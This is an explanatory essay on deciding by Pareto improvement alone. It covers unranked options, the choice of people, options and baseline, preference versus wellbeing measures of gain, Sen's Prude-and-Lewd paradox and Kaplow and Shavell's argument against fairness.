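# Deciding by Pareto improvement alone, and the choices the Pareto ordering leaves unranked

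## What a Pareto improvement is and why it ranks so few options

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. It is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist who rejected adding up or comparing the satisfactions of different people. Economists and philosophers use the idea to test whether a change is for the better. Miller (1998), in *Pareto principle*, imagines a group that has divided a basket of fruit, with an apple going to one person and peaches or cherries to others. If the members can swap fruit so that some enjoy what they have more and nobody enjoys it less, the principle implies that they should swap, and keep swapping until no such exchange remains.

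Few people object to a swap that makes someone better off and no one worse off. But most decisions that people argue about help some and hurt others, and the Pareto test does not rank the options in those cases.

Option x *dominates* option y if moving from y to x is a Pareto improvement. An option is *Pareto-efficient* if no feasible option dominates it. Two options form an *unranked pair* if some people do better under one and some do better under the other, so that neither dominates. The economist Oskar Lange described dominance in terms of vectors that list each person's utility (a number for how well that person does) in a fixed order. One vector is greater than another if at least one entry is greater and none is less.

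Suppose three options give two people (4, 4), (6, 5) and (9, 3). The second option dominates the first because both people do better under it. The third is unranked against the other two because person 1 does best under it and person 2 does worst. So (6, 5) and (9, 3) are efficient and (4, 4) is not. But an efficient option doesn't always dominate an inefficient one, since person 2 loses a point in moving from (4, 4) to (9, 3). John Hicks (1939) made the same observation about whole economies in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. There is an indefinite number of efficient arrangements, which differ in how they distribute wealth, and many of them can't be reached from any given starting point without someone losing.

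The principle behind the test has a weak and a strong form. Under the *weak Pareto principle*, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), x is better than y if everyone strictly prefers x. Under the *strong Pareto principle*, x is better than y if at least one person strictly prefers x and nobody prefers y. This form is stronger because it also covers cases where some people are indifferent. Wikipedia's *Pareto efficiency* uses "strong" differently, reserving "strong Pareto improvement" for a change that benefits everyone, which is the kind of change the weak principle requires. A better bus timetable in one town doesn't affect most of the country, so the weak principle does not apply to it, but it is an improvement under the strong principle as long as nobody in the town loses.

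### Three people and four options

Suppose three people rank four options from best to worst:

- Person 1: a, b, c, d
- Person 2: b, c, a, d
- Person 3: c, a, b, d

Four options make six pairs. The table shows which member of each pair each person prefers.

| Pair | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b | a | unranked |
| a and c | a | c | c | unranked |
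| b and c | b | b | c | unranked |
| a and d | a | a | a | a dominates d |
| b and d | b | b | b | b dominates d |
| c and d | c | c | c | c dominates d |

Everyone puts d last, so the test ranks the three pairs that contain d. It leaves a, b and c unranked against each other, and all three are efficient. If the group now has d, it can move to any of the others without hurting anyone, but the test gives no reason to pick one over another, and if the group now has a, no move passes the test.

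Majority voting does not obviously solve the problem. Without d, these are the rankings the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to show how majority voting can go in a circle: a beats b by two votes to one, b beats c by two to one, and c beats a by two to one. The Pareto test never produces such a circle, and it avoids one here by leaving all three pairs unranked.

The three rankings it does produce are also fragile. If a fourth person joins who ranks the options d, c, b, a from best to worst, d is no longer worse for everyone, and all six pairs are unranked. One such person in a group of four million would have the same effect.

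### Why "unranked" does not mean "equally good"

A ranking with gaps like these can still be consistent. If x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. Such a relation is transitive but not complete, and is usually called an incomplete ordering. Weymark works with orderings of this type in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, and says that society does not rank a pair of options when two people have opposite strict preferences over it. Amartya Sen's Pareto extension rule instead treats such a pair as tied.

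A small change to the example shows how leaving a and b unranked differs from ranking them as equally good. Let a+ be option a with a small extra benefit for person 1 and no difference to anyone else, so that a+ dominates a. If a and b were equally good, a+ would also be better than b. But person 2 still prefers b to a+, so the test leaves that pair unranked too. It would do so even if the benefit to person 1 were much larger, provided person 2 still preferred b.

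The Pareto test counts two options as equally good only when every person is indifferent between them. That verdict assumes nothing about whose interests count for more. Calling a and b equally good, however, would mean judging that the gains to persons 1 and 3 from choosing a over b exactly offset the loss to person 2, and the test is supposed to avoid judgements of that kind.

### How economists came to rely on the Pareto comparison

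Economists adopted the Pareto criterion, even though it ranks so few options, because of a dispute in the 1930s over whether one person's gain can be compared in size with another's loss. Philosophers and economists call such a comparison an interpersonal comparison.

The economists who then dominated the study of welfare in England, A. C. Pigou above all, made such comparisons freely. Their best-known argument was that redistributing income from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, as long as it does not reduce production. They reasoned that the more a person has of anything, including income, the less they value one more unit, so an extra pound means less to the rich than to the poor.

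Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, identified the flaw in this argument. The law of diminishing marginal utility describes how one person ranks alternatives, but the argument applies it to two people. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A or watch what A buys. But if they disagree about how A's satisfaction from £1,000 a year compares with B's from £2,000, asking won't settle it, because A and B may each insist on being the more satisfied, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. Robbins wrote that we might be indignant if a visitor from another civilisation claimed that members of his caste could get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste, but "we could not refute him".

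The economist W. S. Jevons raised this doubt before Robbins did. In an 1871 passage reprinted in Levy and Peart's *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (2016), he wrote that "every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind", and added that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another without anyone ever finding out. The utilities in the three options from earlier, (4, 4), (6, 5) and (9, 3), add up to 8, 11 and 12, so the third option has the highest total. If person 2 in fact feels everything a thousand times more strongly, the totals become 4,004, 5,006 and 3,009, and the third option drops from first place to last. The Pareto ranking does not change. (6, 5) still dominates (4, 4), and (9, 3) is still unranked against both, because the test compares each person's position only with that same person's position under another option.

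Robbins was willing to compare people's satisfaction, although readers often think he wanted such comparisons banned. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a 1938 article in which he professed a "provisional utilitarianism" and agreed that economists should assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction and explore what follows. He objected to presenting this assumption as a scientific finding, when its justification was "more ethical than scientific".

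Economists who wanted to give advice with the authority of science needed another basis for it. Hicks compared their position to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers, all working on different principles. The investigator could discard them and use a private one, which Hicks considered the method of prophets, or average the readings. But an average needs weights, and equal weights are only one possible set. Hicks preferred to begin with changes that benefit some people without harming others, because these require no averaging. The "new welfare economics" started from this idea. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen describes how economists in this field used the Pareto comparison as their one basic criterion from the 1940s onwards. Much of the later work, Sen adds, was only about whether any Pareto improvements remained to be made, regardless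 of how wealth was distributed.

The limits of the Pareto criterion were obvious from the start. In 1938, Roy Harrod asked how an economist who accepted Robbins's argument could defend the repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain, since repeal helped people who bought bread but hurt those who grew wheat. HET Website's *The Paretian System* recounts his challenge and his conclusion that strict incomparability rules out "all prescriptions whatever". Interfluidity's *Welfare economics* makes the same point about free trade in general, which impoverishes some skilled workers even where it increases total output. Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor hoped to solve the problem with compensation tests, which are based on whether the winners could compensate the losers. Backhouse and Nishizawa (2010) judge that attempt a failure in *Welfare Economics, Old and New*.

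Robbins also argued that even proof that a policy raises total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to carry it out. If he is right, the same applies to unanimous gains, because "everyone prefers x" is a fact about people and "we should do x" is a recommendation. This makes it harder to claim that the Pareto principle is scientific. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, finds that the separation Robbins proposed between the two fields clashed with the basic assumptions of the new welfare economics. The Pareto principle is a value judgement, though one that unusually many people share.

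### The case for acting only on unanimous improvements

Its defenders appeal to this breadth of agreement. Hicks thought a change that benefits some and damages nobody counts as a gain from any point of view, so a liberal and a socialist could both accept it. Nobody has to make a sacrifice for someone else's benefit, and nobody has to decide how much one person's happiness weighs against another's, which would give whoever decided it a good deal of power.

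Murray Rothbard, in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, states the case in its strictest form, as the Unanimity Rule. If even one person loses, any claim that society has gained contains an ethical judgement about the relative importance of the winners and the losers, which economics cannot supply. Rothbard compares two changes that each benefit 99 percent of people and harm one percent. In the first, the majority enslaves the minority. In the second, the majority withdraws a government subsidy from the minority. The total gains and losses might be about the same, but hardly anyone would judge the two changes alike.

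This is a good argument against settling such questions by adding up utilities, but it gives little support to the Pareto test, which also does not distinguish between the two changes. Neither is a Pareto improvement, and freeing the slaves afterwards would not be one either if their owners lost by it. The test protects people against losing what they have now, whether or not they have a right to it.

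People tend to confuse two claims about Pareto improvements. The first is that a Pareto improvement makes things better. Kaplow (2005), in *Pareto Principle and Competing Principles*, calls the underlying principle "seemingly incontrovertible", although it can conflict with principles that give weight to something besides how well off people are. The second is that only a Pareto improvement justifies a change. The Pareto comparison is appealing mostly because of the first claim, and someone can accept that claim while rejecting the second, as Robbins did in practice. Boadway and Bruce (1984) likewise find nothing wrong with the principle itself, but point out that an ordering based on it alone is incomplete. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem founded modern social choice theory, argued in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) that this kind of welfare economics could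 not guide social policy and mattered only as a preliminary.

A Pareto-only rule approves a change only if it is a Pareto improvement on the baseline. The baseline is the situation against which the rule's user measures gains and losses, and it stays in place if no change is approved. The rule therefore always yields a decision, even though the Pareto ordering leaves some pairs of options unranked. When the ordering doesn't rank a proposed change against the baseline, the rule keeps the baseline without establishing that it is better.

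Anyone applying such a rule must first settle several questions that the definition leaves open. They must decide whose gains and losses count, which options are available, and whether the baseline is the present situation or something else, such as what would happen without intervention. They also need a measure of "better off", and their choice can decide the outcome. If envy counts as a loss, even giving everyone more of every good may fail the test, as the economist Melvin Reder complained. When results are uncertain, they must choose between judging by what people expect beforehand (*ex ante*) and by how things turn out (*ex post*). If several changes pass, as a, b and c all did against d, they need a way to choose one, and that choice may permanently rule out the others. If a promising change fails because a few people lose, they must decide whether to drop it or add payments to the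 losers so that it passes.

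## Choosing the people, the options and the baseline

Two people can apply the Pareto test correctly to the same proposal and still disagree about whether it passes, because the test doesn't specify which people to count, which options to compare or which baseline to measure from.

### Whose gains and losses count

Two people who sign a contract normally both expect to gain from it. In *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency in Economic Analysis of Law*, Chapman considers a case in which C loses A's business because A signs a contract with C's competitor, B. The contract is a Pareto improvement if only A and B count, but if C counts too, the Pareto ordering doesn't rank the situations before and after it. Chapman notes that economists tend not to worry about such losses, because the business went to whoever was willing to pay more for it. Under a Pareto-only rule, however, C's loss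 would block the contract, so anyone who wants to allow ordinary competition has to exclude competitors' losses before applying the test.

Counting more people rarely helps a proposal. One more person can undo a ranking, as the fourth person did in the earlier example with options a to d, but no number of added winners can make up for a loss. Adding a person turns a change into an improvement only if the change makes no difference to anyone already counted and the new person gains from it.

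James Buchanan, an American economist who treated politics as a form of exchange, wanted everyone in the political community to be a party to its basic agreements. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, point out that this leaves no third parties to suffer from a deal they had not joined. That holds only if the community's decisions do not affect foreigners or people not yet born.

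If future people do not count, a policy passes the Pareto test even if it enriches everyone now alive by making people in the next century worse off. But counting future people is difficult, because a large change in energy or transport policy affects where people live and whom they meet, and therefore which children they have. Suppose Ana will be born in 2090 if a government adopts a climate policy, and Ben will be born instead if it does not. The Pareto test compares each person's position with and without the policy, but Ana has no position without it because she would not exist, and Ben has none with it. Broome, in *Efficiency and Future Generations*, finds that common notions of efficiency fail when the options differ in who exists or in how many people exist. He supplies a new notion that preserves the standard economic lessons about harms such as greenhouse gas emissions but makes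 those lessons less useful in practice.

### How the options are described

Chapman also describes a factory on a stream whose downstream users have a right to clean water. Suppose it costs the factory £100,000 a year to keep the stream clean, and bottled water for all the users would cost £30,000. If the only options are a clean stream and a dirty one, the dirty one fails because the users lose. But the factory could pollute the stream and buy the users bottled water. If they are just as happy with that, they lose nothing and the factory saves £70,000, so this option passes. The description of each option also has to include who pays. If a court lets the factory pollute and the users have to buy the same bottled water themselves, the change fails.

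Taxes raise the same problem, since a tax considered on its own makes everyone who pays it worse off. In *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958), first published in German in 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed a method of voting that avoids this. As Filoso explains in *The Impossible Unanimity* (2026), parliament would vote on each new item of spending together with the taxes to fund it, and would approve the package only unanimously or nearly so. Suppose street lighting costs 10 and is worth 8 to one resident and 4 to another. If they split the cost equally, the second resident pays 5 for something worth 4, and the package fails. If they pay 7 and 3, each comes out 1 ahead and it passes. Sixteen US states now require a supermajority to raise taxes, but Filoso notes that their thresholds apply to the revenue alone.

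Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, goes further and treats complete lists of decisions as the real alternatives. The US Congress considers public works projects one at a time, but each Congress ends up with a single list of them. Suppose one project gives two districts +5 and −2, and another gives them −2 and +5. Each project fails alone, but together they give both districts +3. As long as the baseline stays the same, adding options to the comparison can't make a passing change fail, and it may turn up one that passes. But twenty projects produce more than a million possible lists, so nobody will test them all, and whoever decides which ones to test has much control over what passes.

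### Measuring from the present, from inaction or from rights

Suppose two people now have (10, 10), and a trend already under way will take them to (8, 12) if nobody acts. A proposed policy would take them to (9, 13) instead. The policy is a Pareto improvement over what will happen without it, since both people gain a point, but not over the present, since person 1 loses a point.

The baseline is also supposed to stay in place if no change is approved, but here the present can't stay in place. If the policy is rejected because it fails against (10, 10), the two people get (8, 12). The policy dominates that outcome, so a rule meant to select Pareto improvements has blocked one. The rule can also make the opposite mistake. If inaction would lead to (12, 12), a policy that gives (11, 11) passes against the present even though both people would do better without it.

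The outcome of inaction is therefore the better baseline for someone deciding whether to act, but nobody can observe it in advance. Supporters of the policy have a reason to forecast (8, 12), and opponents have a reason to forecast that things will stay as they are. A cautious user could require a policy to pass against both baselines, here by giving person 1 at least 10 and person 2 at least 12.

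A baseline of rights depends on why people have what they have. Suppose the trend arises because person 2 takes fish from person 1's waters. If person 2 respected person 1's rights, the two would stay at (10, 10), so the policy fails. Suppose instead that person 1 owes person 2 a debt of 3 and refuses to pay. Payment would put them at (7, 13), so the policy passes.

| Baseline | Position | Person 1 under the policy | Person 2 under the policy | Result |
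|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present | (10, 10) | −1 | +3 | fails |
| Inaction | (8, 12) | +1 | +1 | passes |
| Rights, if person 2 is taking person 1's fish | (10, 10) | −1 | +3 | fails |
| Rights, if person 1 owes person 2 a debt | (7, 13) | +2 | 0 | passes |

Buchanan defended the present as the starting point for reform, but one of his examples depends on a forecast. Buchanan (1975), in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, imagines that A and B would have 10 and 2 if they lived without law and had to spend effort on attack and defence. They agree to disarm and each gains 5, so they now have 15 and 7. Later A comes to believe that B has grown stronger, and that without law they would have 6 each. A may then willingly accept a change to 13 and 9, despite losing 2 relative to the present, because A no longer expects 15 and 7 to last.

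Wicksell's voting rule has yet another baseline. Rae reads it as requiring unanimity to sustain spending as well as to increase it, which makes the baseline no spending rather than last year's budget. Rae mentions Landgrebe, a congressman from Indiana who claimed to have voted against every nonmilitary appropriation in the 92nd Congress. Under strict unanimity, his vote alone would have ended all of those appropriations if the baseline were no spending, but would only have blocked changes to them if the baseline were the existing budget.

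### A right to pollute or a right to clean air

In *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, Glick and Lozada (2021) analyse a firm that pollutes the air, first assuming that it has a right to pollute and then that its victims have a right to clean air. The following figures illustrate their case. At full output the firm earns 100 and the pollution costs nearby residents 80. At half output it earns 80 and the pollution costs them 30.

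| Arrangement | Firm | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Full output, no payment | 100 | −80 |
| No output | 0 | 0 |
| Half output, residents pay the firm 30 | 110 | −60 |
| Half output, firm pays the residents 40 | 40 | 10 |

The firm could run at half output under either of two deals, and the air would be equally dirty under both. In the first, the residents pay the firm 30, and in the second, the firm pays the residents 40. If the firm has a right to pollute, the baseline is full output, and only the first deal is a Pareto improvement, because the firm loses 60 under the second. If the residents have a right to clean air, the baseline is no output, and only the second deal is a Pareto improvement.

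Unlike in the previous example, a cautious user also cannot find an arrangement that passes the Pareto test from both baselines. The firm would need at least 100 and the residents at least 0, but half output leaves only 50 to divide between them, and the other two output levels leave less.

According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will settle on the same output whoever holds the right, so the baseline would decide who pays but not how much pollution there is. Glick and Lozada reject this conclusion. Residents who have to buy clean air have less money left and usually want less of it, while residents who receive payments can afford to insist on more. The difference may be small when the payments are small relative to incomes. In an extreme case that Glick and Lozada quote, two men are dying in a desert with one barrel of water between them, and whoever starts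 with the right to it will keep it.

### Unjust holdings

If the baseline includes the theft, a Pareto-only rule blocks the return of stolen land because the current holder would be worse off, just as it blocks freeing slaves at their owners' expense. Rae objects that requiring consent entitles a person to keep a twenty-seventh fur coat when someone else's sick child needs food.

Wicksell thought taxation by consent was just only if people started from a just distribution, and Filoso quotes his remark that it would be absurd to speak of "a just part of an unjust whole". Inheritance taxes, wealth taxes and land reform were supposed to correct the distribution first. But these measures impose net losses on the rich, so they cannot pass under a unanimity rule. Someone has to adopt them under a different rule before voting by consent begins.

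Using rights as the baseline can avoid this. If the baseline is the rightful owner's possession of the land, the present holder has no legitimate gain to lose. But whoever sets that baseline needs a theory of who is entitled to what, and people disagree about entitlements at least as much as about the policies they want to test.

### The case for starting from the present

Buchanan insisted that starting from the present does not mean approving of it. He acknowledged that almost everyone would prefer some other arrangement, but argued that "we start from here" and that a proposal has to show how to get from here to there.

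He also argued that people need to know what to expect. Someone who plants an orchard has to wait years for the apples, and planting is riskier if the state might reassign the trees. Buchanan cared more about predictability than stability, so rights could change as long as the changes followed known rules. Predictability is a good reason not to take people's holdings without warning, but it favours the present arrangement only when people expect it to continue. If the two people in the earlier example already expect (8, 12), a policy that gives them (9, 13) disappoints neither.

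The present also looks like a neutral starting point, because people can identify it without first agreeing on a theory of justice. When critics propose to impose some other distribution, Buchanan asks who would impose it and where they got the right, and Munger and Vanberg press the same challenge. Critics who call the present illegitimate need a measure of legitimacy that does not depend on agreement, and Buchanan doubted that anyone could provide one. His doubt may be justified, but it is a reason to withhold judgement between the present and its alternatives, whereas a rule that keeps the present favours it. Munger and Vanberg illustrate this with five voters and a two-thirds rule. The present arrangement stays if three want a change and two oppose it, and it also stays if all five reverse their preferences.

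Buchanan's remaining argument is that only the person affected knows what would make up for a loss, so an expert's claim that a reform benefits everyone is a guess until everyone has agreed to it. That is a sound reason to ask people before changing their position. But Buchanan accepted that many people never agreed to the present arrangement either, and that governments and individuals may have violated its terms many times. He held that we must still evaluate it as if it were legitimate. His rule therefore requires consent to change the present arrangement but not to keep it.

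Keeping the status quo can also hurt people, as a dispute in Virginia showed. Cedar rust is a fungus that lives alternately on red cedars and apple trees. It does not reduce the value of the cedars, but it destroys the leaves and fruit of apple trees within a radius of at least two miles. The only practical remedy was to cut down the cedars near orchards, and a state law required their owners to do so. One group of owners offered to prove that they would lose at least $5,000 to $7,000, but they received only $100 for the cost of removal, along with the use of the felled trees. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). It reasoned that doing nothing and letting the disease ruin the orchards would have been "none the less a choice".

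Petach's *Whose State and Whose Economy?* recounts a debate about this case between Buchanan and the economist Warren Samuels. Samuels argued that a requirement of unanimous consent gives no guidance when neither action nor inaction would receive it. The cedar owners would have vetoed the law, and the apple growers would have vetoed its absence. Taking the present as the baseline counts only the cedar owners' veto, and Samuels saw this as a defence of whatever power structure exists. Buchanan replied that people can trade to their mutual benefit if the state specifies property rights in advance and leaves them alone, but that nobody has a reason to organise a trade if the state may redefine those rights at any time. But before the growers and the cedar owners could trade, someone had to decide whether an owner had the right to keep infected trees or a grower had the right to an orchard free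 of rust.

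## Choosing between preferences and wellbeing as the measure of gain

Suppose the Virginia apple growers had paid the cedar owners enough to satisfy all of them. A farmer in the same county owns neither cedars nor apple trees, but thinks it wrong to fell living trees and wants the felling stopped. The felling will make no difference to his own life. Whether the deal is a Pareto improvement depends on whether his objection counts as a loss.

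It does under the *preference version* of the test, in which a change makes someone worse off if they prefer the situation without it. Under the *wellbeing version*, a change makes someone worse off only if their own life goes worse, so the farmer loses nothing and the deal passes.

Economists mostly use the preference version. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) notes that they generally define a person's utility as the satisfaction of that person's preferences over states of the world, which include what happens to everyone else. Arrow's concept of preference is just as broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it covers people's "values" about society as well as their "tastes" in what they consume. But the two versions are easy to confuse. In his Nobel lecture, Sen describes a Pareto improvement as a change that raises someone's utility and does not "harm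 the interest of anyone", and a change can harm people's interests while giving them what they want.

### Where the two versions disagree

Two families agree to swap flats, and one doesn't know its new flat has lead pipes. Both prefer the swap, so it passes the preference version, although it will damage the health of one family's children. Chang describes how the economist John Harsanyi answered such cases by distinguishing the "manifest" preferences people show in their behaviour from the "true" preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a fit state to choose. Counting only true preferences blocks the swap. But nobody can observe what the family would want if it knew everything, so someone has to work it out, which is harder still when people disagree about how likely an outcome is.

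People also adjust their wants to what they can get, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. A woman who grew up in a place where girls did not go to school may have no wish to study. If the government closes the only college that would take her, she doesn't mind, and the closure counts as a Pareto improvement under the preference version provided that it saves someone else money and nobody objects. She may know all the facts and reason well, so Harsanyi's correction might not change the result. The wellbeing version can count her loss, but only if whoever applies it thinks that education would be good for her whether or not she wants it. That judgement is risky, because a nun has also stopped wanting things that most people want, and few would say that her preferences need correcting.

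Addiction causes a similar problem. A heavy smoker prefers cheap cigarettes to expensive ones, but a price cut may shorten her life. Someone may likewise prefer a chatbot that flatters them to one that doesn't.

In all these cases, the preference version counts changes as improvements even though they make someone's life go worse. When someone morally disapproves of a change, however, it rules the change out even if nobody's life would go worse. Sen distinguished "sympathy", as when someone suffers at the thought of caged hens and gains wellbeing when a farm frees them, from "commitment", as when someone opposes cages purely on principle and gains no wellbeing because they feel no better once the cages have gone.

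Measuring gain by wellbeing removes some envy from the Pareto test, but not all of it. A man who would rather his neighbours were poorer, but seldom thinks about it, loses no wellbeing when they prosper. If their success makes him miserable, he does lose wellbeing on any theory that gives weight to happiness. Harsanyi had a separate reason for wanting to exclude envy, along with sadism, resentment and malice. He thought our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another.

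### How one person can block every change

Suppose a project would bring £100,000 to the other residents of a village and cost one envious resident nothing. He minds each pound they gain as much as he would mind losing a pound himself. The project therefore fails the preference version of the Pareto test unless the others pay him. A payment of £50,000 would just offset his envy of the £50,000 they keep. If he minded each of their pounds 99 times as much as one of his own, he would need £99,000. The more envious he is, the larger the share he can demand, so he has a reason to exaggerate his envy.

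If no amount of money would win him over, every change that leaves anyone else better off fails, though changes that benefit only him could still pass. A resident who believes that everyone, herself included, should live exactly as their grandparents did would block those too. Her objection alone would keep the baseline in place permanently, however many people want to leave it and however little the change would affect her.

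Hostile preferences create a different problem when a decision-maker adds up satisfactions. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it found the presence of a small minority disagreeable. If the majority is large enough, its relief could outweigh the suffering of the minority it expels. A Pareto test rules out the expulsion because the minority would be worse off. But if the test uses preferences, a single bigot can block any improvement in the minority's position.

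### The Prude, the Lewd and the book

A Pareto test based on preferences can also approve changes that override people's choices about their own lives, if it counts other people's preferences about those lives. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) began with decisions that most people consider private, such as whether to have pink or white walls, or to sleep on one's back or belly. A liberal society leaves these decisions to the individual even if a nosey majority disagrees. Sen showed that a very weak form of this idea conflicts with the weak Pareto principle.

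His best-known example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and two people, the Prude and the Lewd. There are three options:

- a: the Prude reads the book
- b: the Lewd reads it
- c: nobody reads it

The Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than expose the Lewd to its influence, so he ranks the options c, a, b. The Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would be even more pleased if the Prude had to, and he thinks it would be a waste if nobody read it, so he ranks them a, b, c.

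The choice between a and c concerns only whether the Prude reads the book. A liberal leaves that to the Prude, who prefers c, so c is better than a. The choice between b and c concerns only whether the Lewd reads it, and the Lewd prefers b, so b is better than c. But both people prefer a to b, so by the Pareto principle a is better than b. These rankings form a cycle, so whichever option society chooses, another is better.

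Sen's theorem generalises this. His condition of minimal liberalism requires only that at least two people each have at least one pair of options on which their own preference settles society's ranking. With three or more options, no decision rule can satisfy both this condition and the weak Pareto principle for every possible set of preferences without sometimes producing cycles. More elaborate accounts of rights have not removed the conflict. Mapping Ignorance describes a result by the philosopher Hun Chung, who found that the problem could still arise when people describe and understand the same events differently.

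A Pareto-only rule avoids the cycle because it omits the two rankings that come from individual rights. The example still shows how much the Pareto ranking depends on the measure of gain. The table compares the preference version with a wellbeing version in which each person's life is affected only by what he himself reads.

| Baseline and proposed change | Preference version | Wellbeing version |
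|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads; let the Lewd read | fails, because the Prude objects | passes, because the Lewd gains and the Prude loses nothing |
| Nobody reads; have the Prude read | fails, because the Prude objects | fails, because the Prude loses |
| The Lewd reads; have the Prude read instead | passes, because both prefer it | fails, because both lose |

Under the preference version, the Prude can keep a ban on the book in place. But if the Lewd already has the book and enjoys it, taking it away and giving it to the Prude, who will hate it, counts as an improvement under the same rule.

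### Discounting preferences, waiving rights or limiting Pareto

One way to avoid the cycle is to ignore preferences about other people's lives. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called these *external preferences*, and contrasted them with personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities. If we count only the Prude's and the Lewd's preferences about their own reading, b dominates both a and c, and the cycle disappears.

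Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because it makes people's chances of getting what they want depend on how much others like or respect them. Chang finds this argument circular, because it looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that such preferences should not count. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that leaving them out was undercounting. Chang prefers to argue for excluding them on the ground that a preference for some people to do worse than others denies equal concern for everyone.

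Dworkin would also exclude preferences that don't meddle in other people's lives, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. By the same reasoning, a planner should treat the satisfaction that environmentalists get from recycling as worthless, and might try to make them recycle less. Chang therefore keeps moral preferences about one's own life and excludes those about how others should live. This distinction seems better, though it won't make every just reform a Pareto improvement. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant supports a segregated law school both because he despises black people and because segregation improves his chances of a place. Even if his contempt is ignored, he still loses when the school desegregates, because his chances of a place fall.

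Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. The cycle would not arise if nobody cared what others read. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds a version of the paradox in the republican account of freedom associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, but argues that this solution is not easily available there. On that account, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, so their freedom shouldn't depend on having tolerant neighbours.

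Others let people give up their rights. The Prude and the Lewd could sign a contract under which the Prude reads the book and the Lewd doesn't. Both prefer this to b, and a right to decide what to read normally includes a right to bargain over it. Chang defends a solution of this kind, in which rights protect only people who choose to invoke them.

However, both men would want to break the contract. The economist Ben Fine noticed in 1975 that the example has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. If each man has a copy, the Prude would rather not read his whether or not the Lewd reads, and the Lewd would rather read his whatever the Prude does. They end up with only the Lewd reading, although both would prefer that only the Prude did. To enforce the contract, someone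 would have to watch what they read. Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, point out that people who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain such bargains by cooperating only as long as the other side does. A rule that requires the men's actual agreement would let them make this trade, but would not let an official impose outcome a on them because both prefer it.

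Saari and Petron propose a limit on rights instead. A person may settle a pair of options only if nobody strongly disagrees. Someone strongly disagrees if they rank the pair the other way round with at least one other option in between. Saari and Petron prove that this limit removes cycles, and that in every cycle of Sen's kind each person strongly disagrees with at least one choice made by someone else. In the book example, however, both men would lose their rights. The Lewd could not choose b over c, because the Prude ranks c first and b last. The only ranking left would be the unanimous one, a over b. The limit also depends on which other options are available, since adding one that nobody will choose can turn a mild disagreement into a strong one.

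Sen concluded that the example shows "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule", though he conceded that there is something central in the idea that a community can't reject its members' unanimous preferences. If we set the principle aside here, the Lewd keeps the book even though both men would rather the Prude had it. But someone then has to decide which unanimous preferences to disregard, and the obvious way is to ask whether a preference is about other people's lives.

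### Kaplow and Shavell's argument against fairness

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell took the conflict as a reason to give up the values that clash with the Pareto principle. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they consider methods that give every possible situation a numerical score. A method is *welfarist* if the score depends only on how much utility each person has. They prove that, given one further assumption, any other method must sometimes score one situation below another even though everyone strictly prefers the first.

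The principle that punishment should fit the crime illustrates how the proof works. Take two legal systems that give each person exactly the same utility. In one, punishments always fit the crime, and in the other they never do. Someone who values fitting punishments for their own sake scores the first system higher, say 100 against 99. Now give everyone in the second system a little extra bread, which they all like. They were indifferent between the two systems before, so they all prefer the second. The further assumption is *continuity*, which here means that a small enough change in the amount of bread changes the score only slightly. So some amount of bread is too small to raise the second system's score from 99 to 100. With that amount, the method still ranks the first system higher, although everyone prefers the second.

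Anyone who rejects continuity can escape this result. Chang defends theories that always follow unanimous preferences and use fairness only where preferences conflict. Under such a theory, an extra crumb of bread for each person would reverse the ranking of the two legal systems, however much fairness counted in other cases. Chang accepts that these theories break conditions social choice theorists often impose, but argues that those conditions are too strict because they rule out plausible moral views.

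Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang accepted the proof in 2003, but objected that it covers only a society whose members' preferences are already fixed. To social choice theorists, welfarism also means that the same formula must apply whatever those preferences are, and proving this takes stronger assumptions. In their 2004 reply, Kaplow and Shavell agreed but considered the point irrelevant because, as they correctly noted, familiar ideas of fairness already give weight to something besides utility within a single society.

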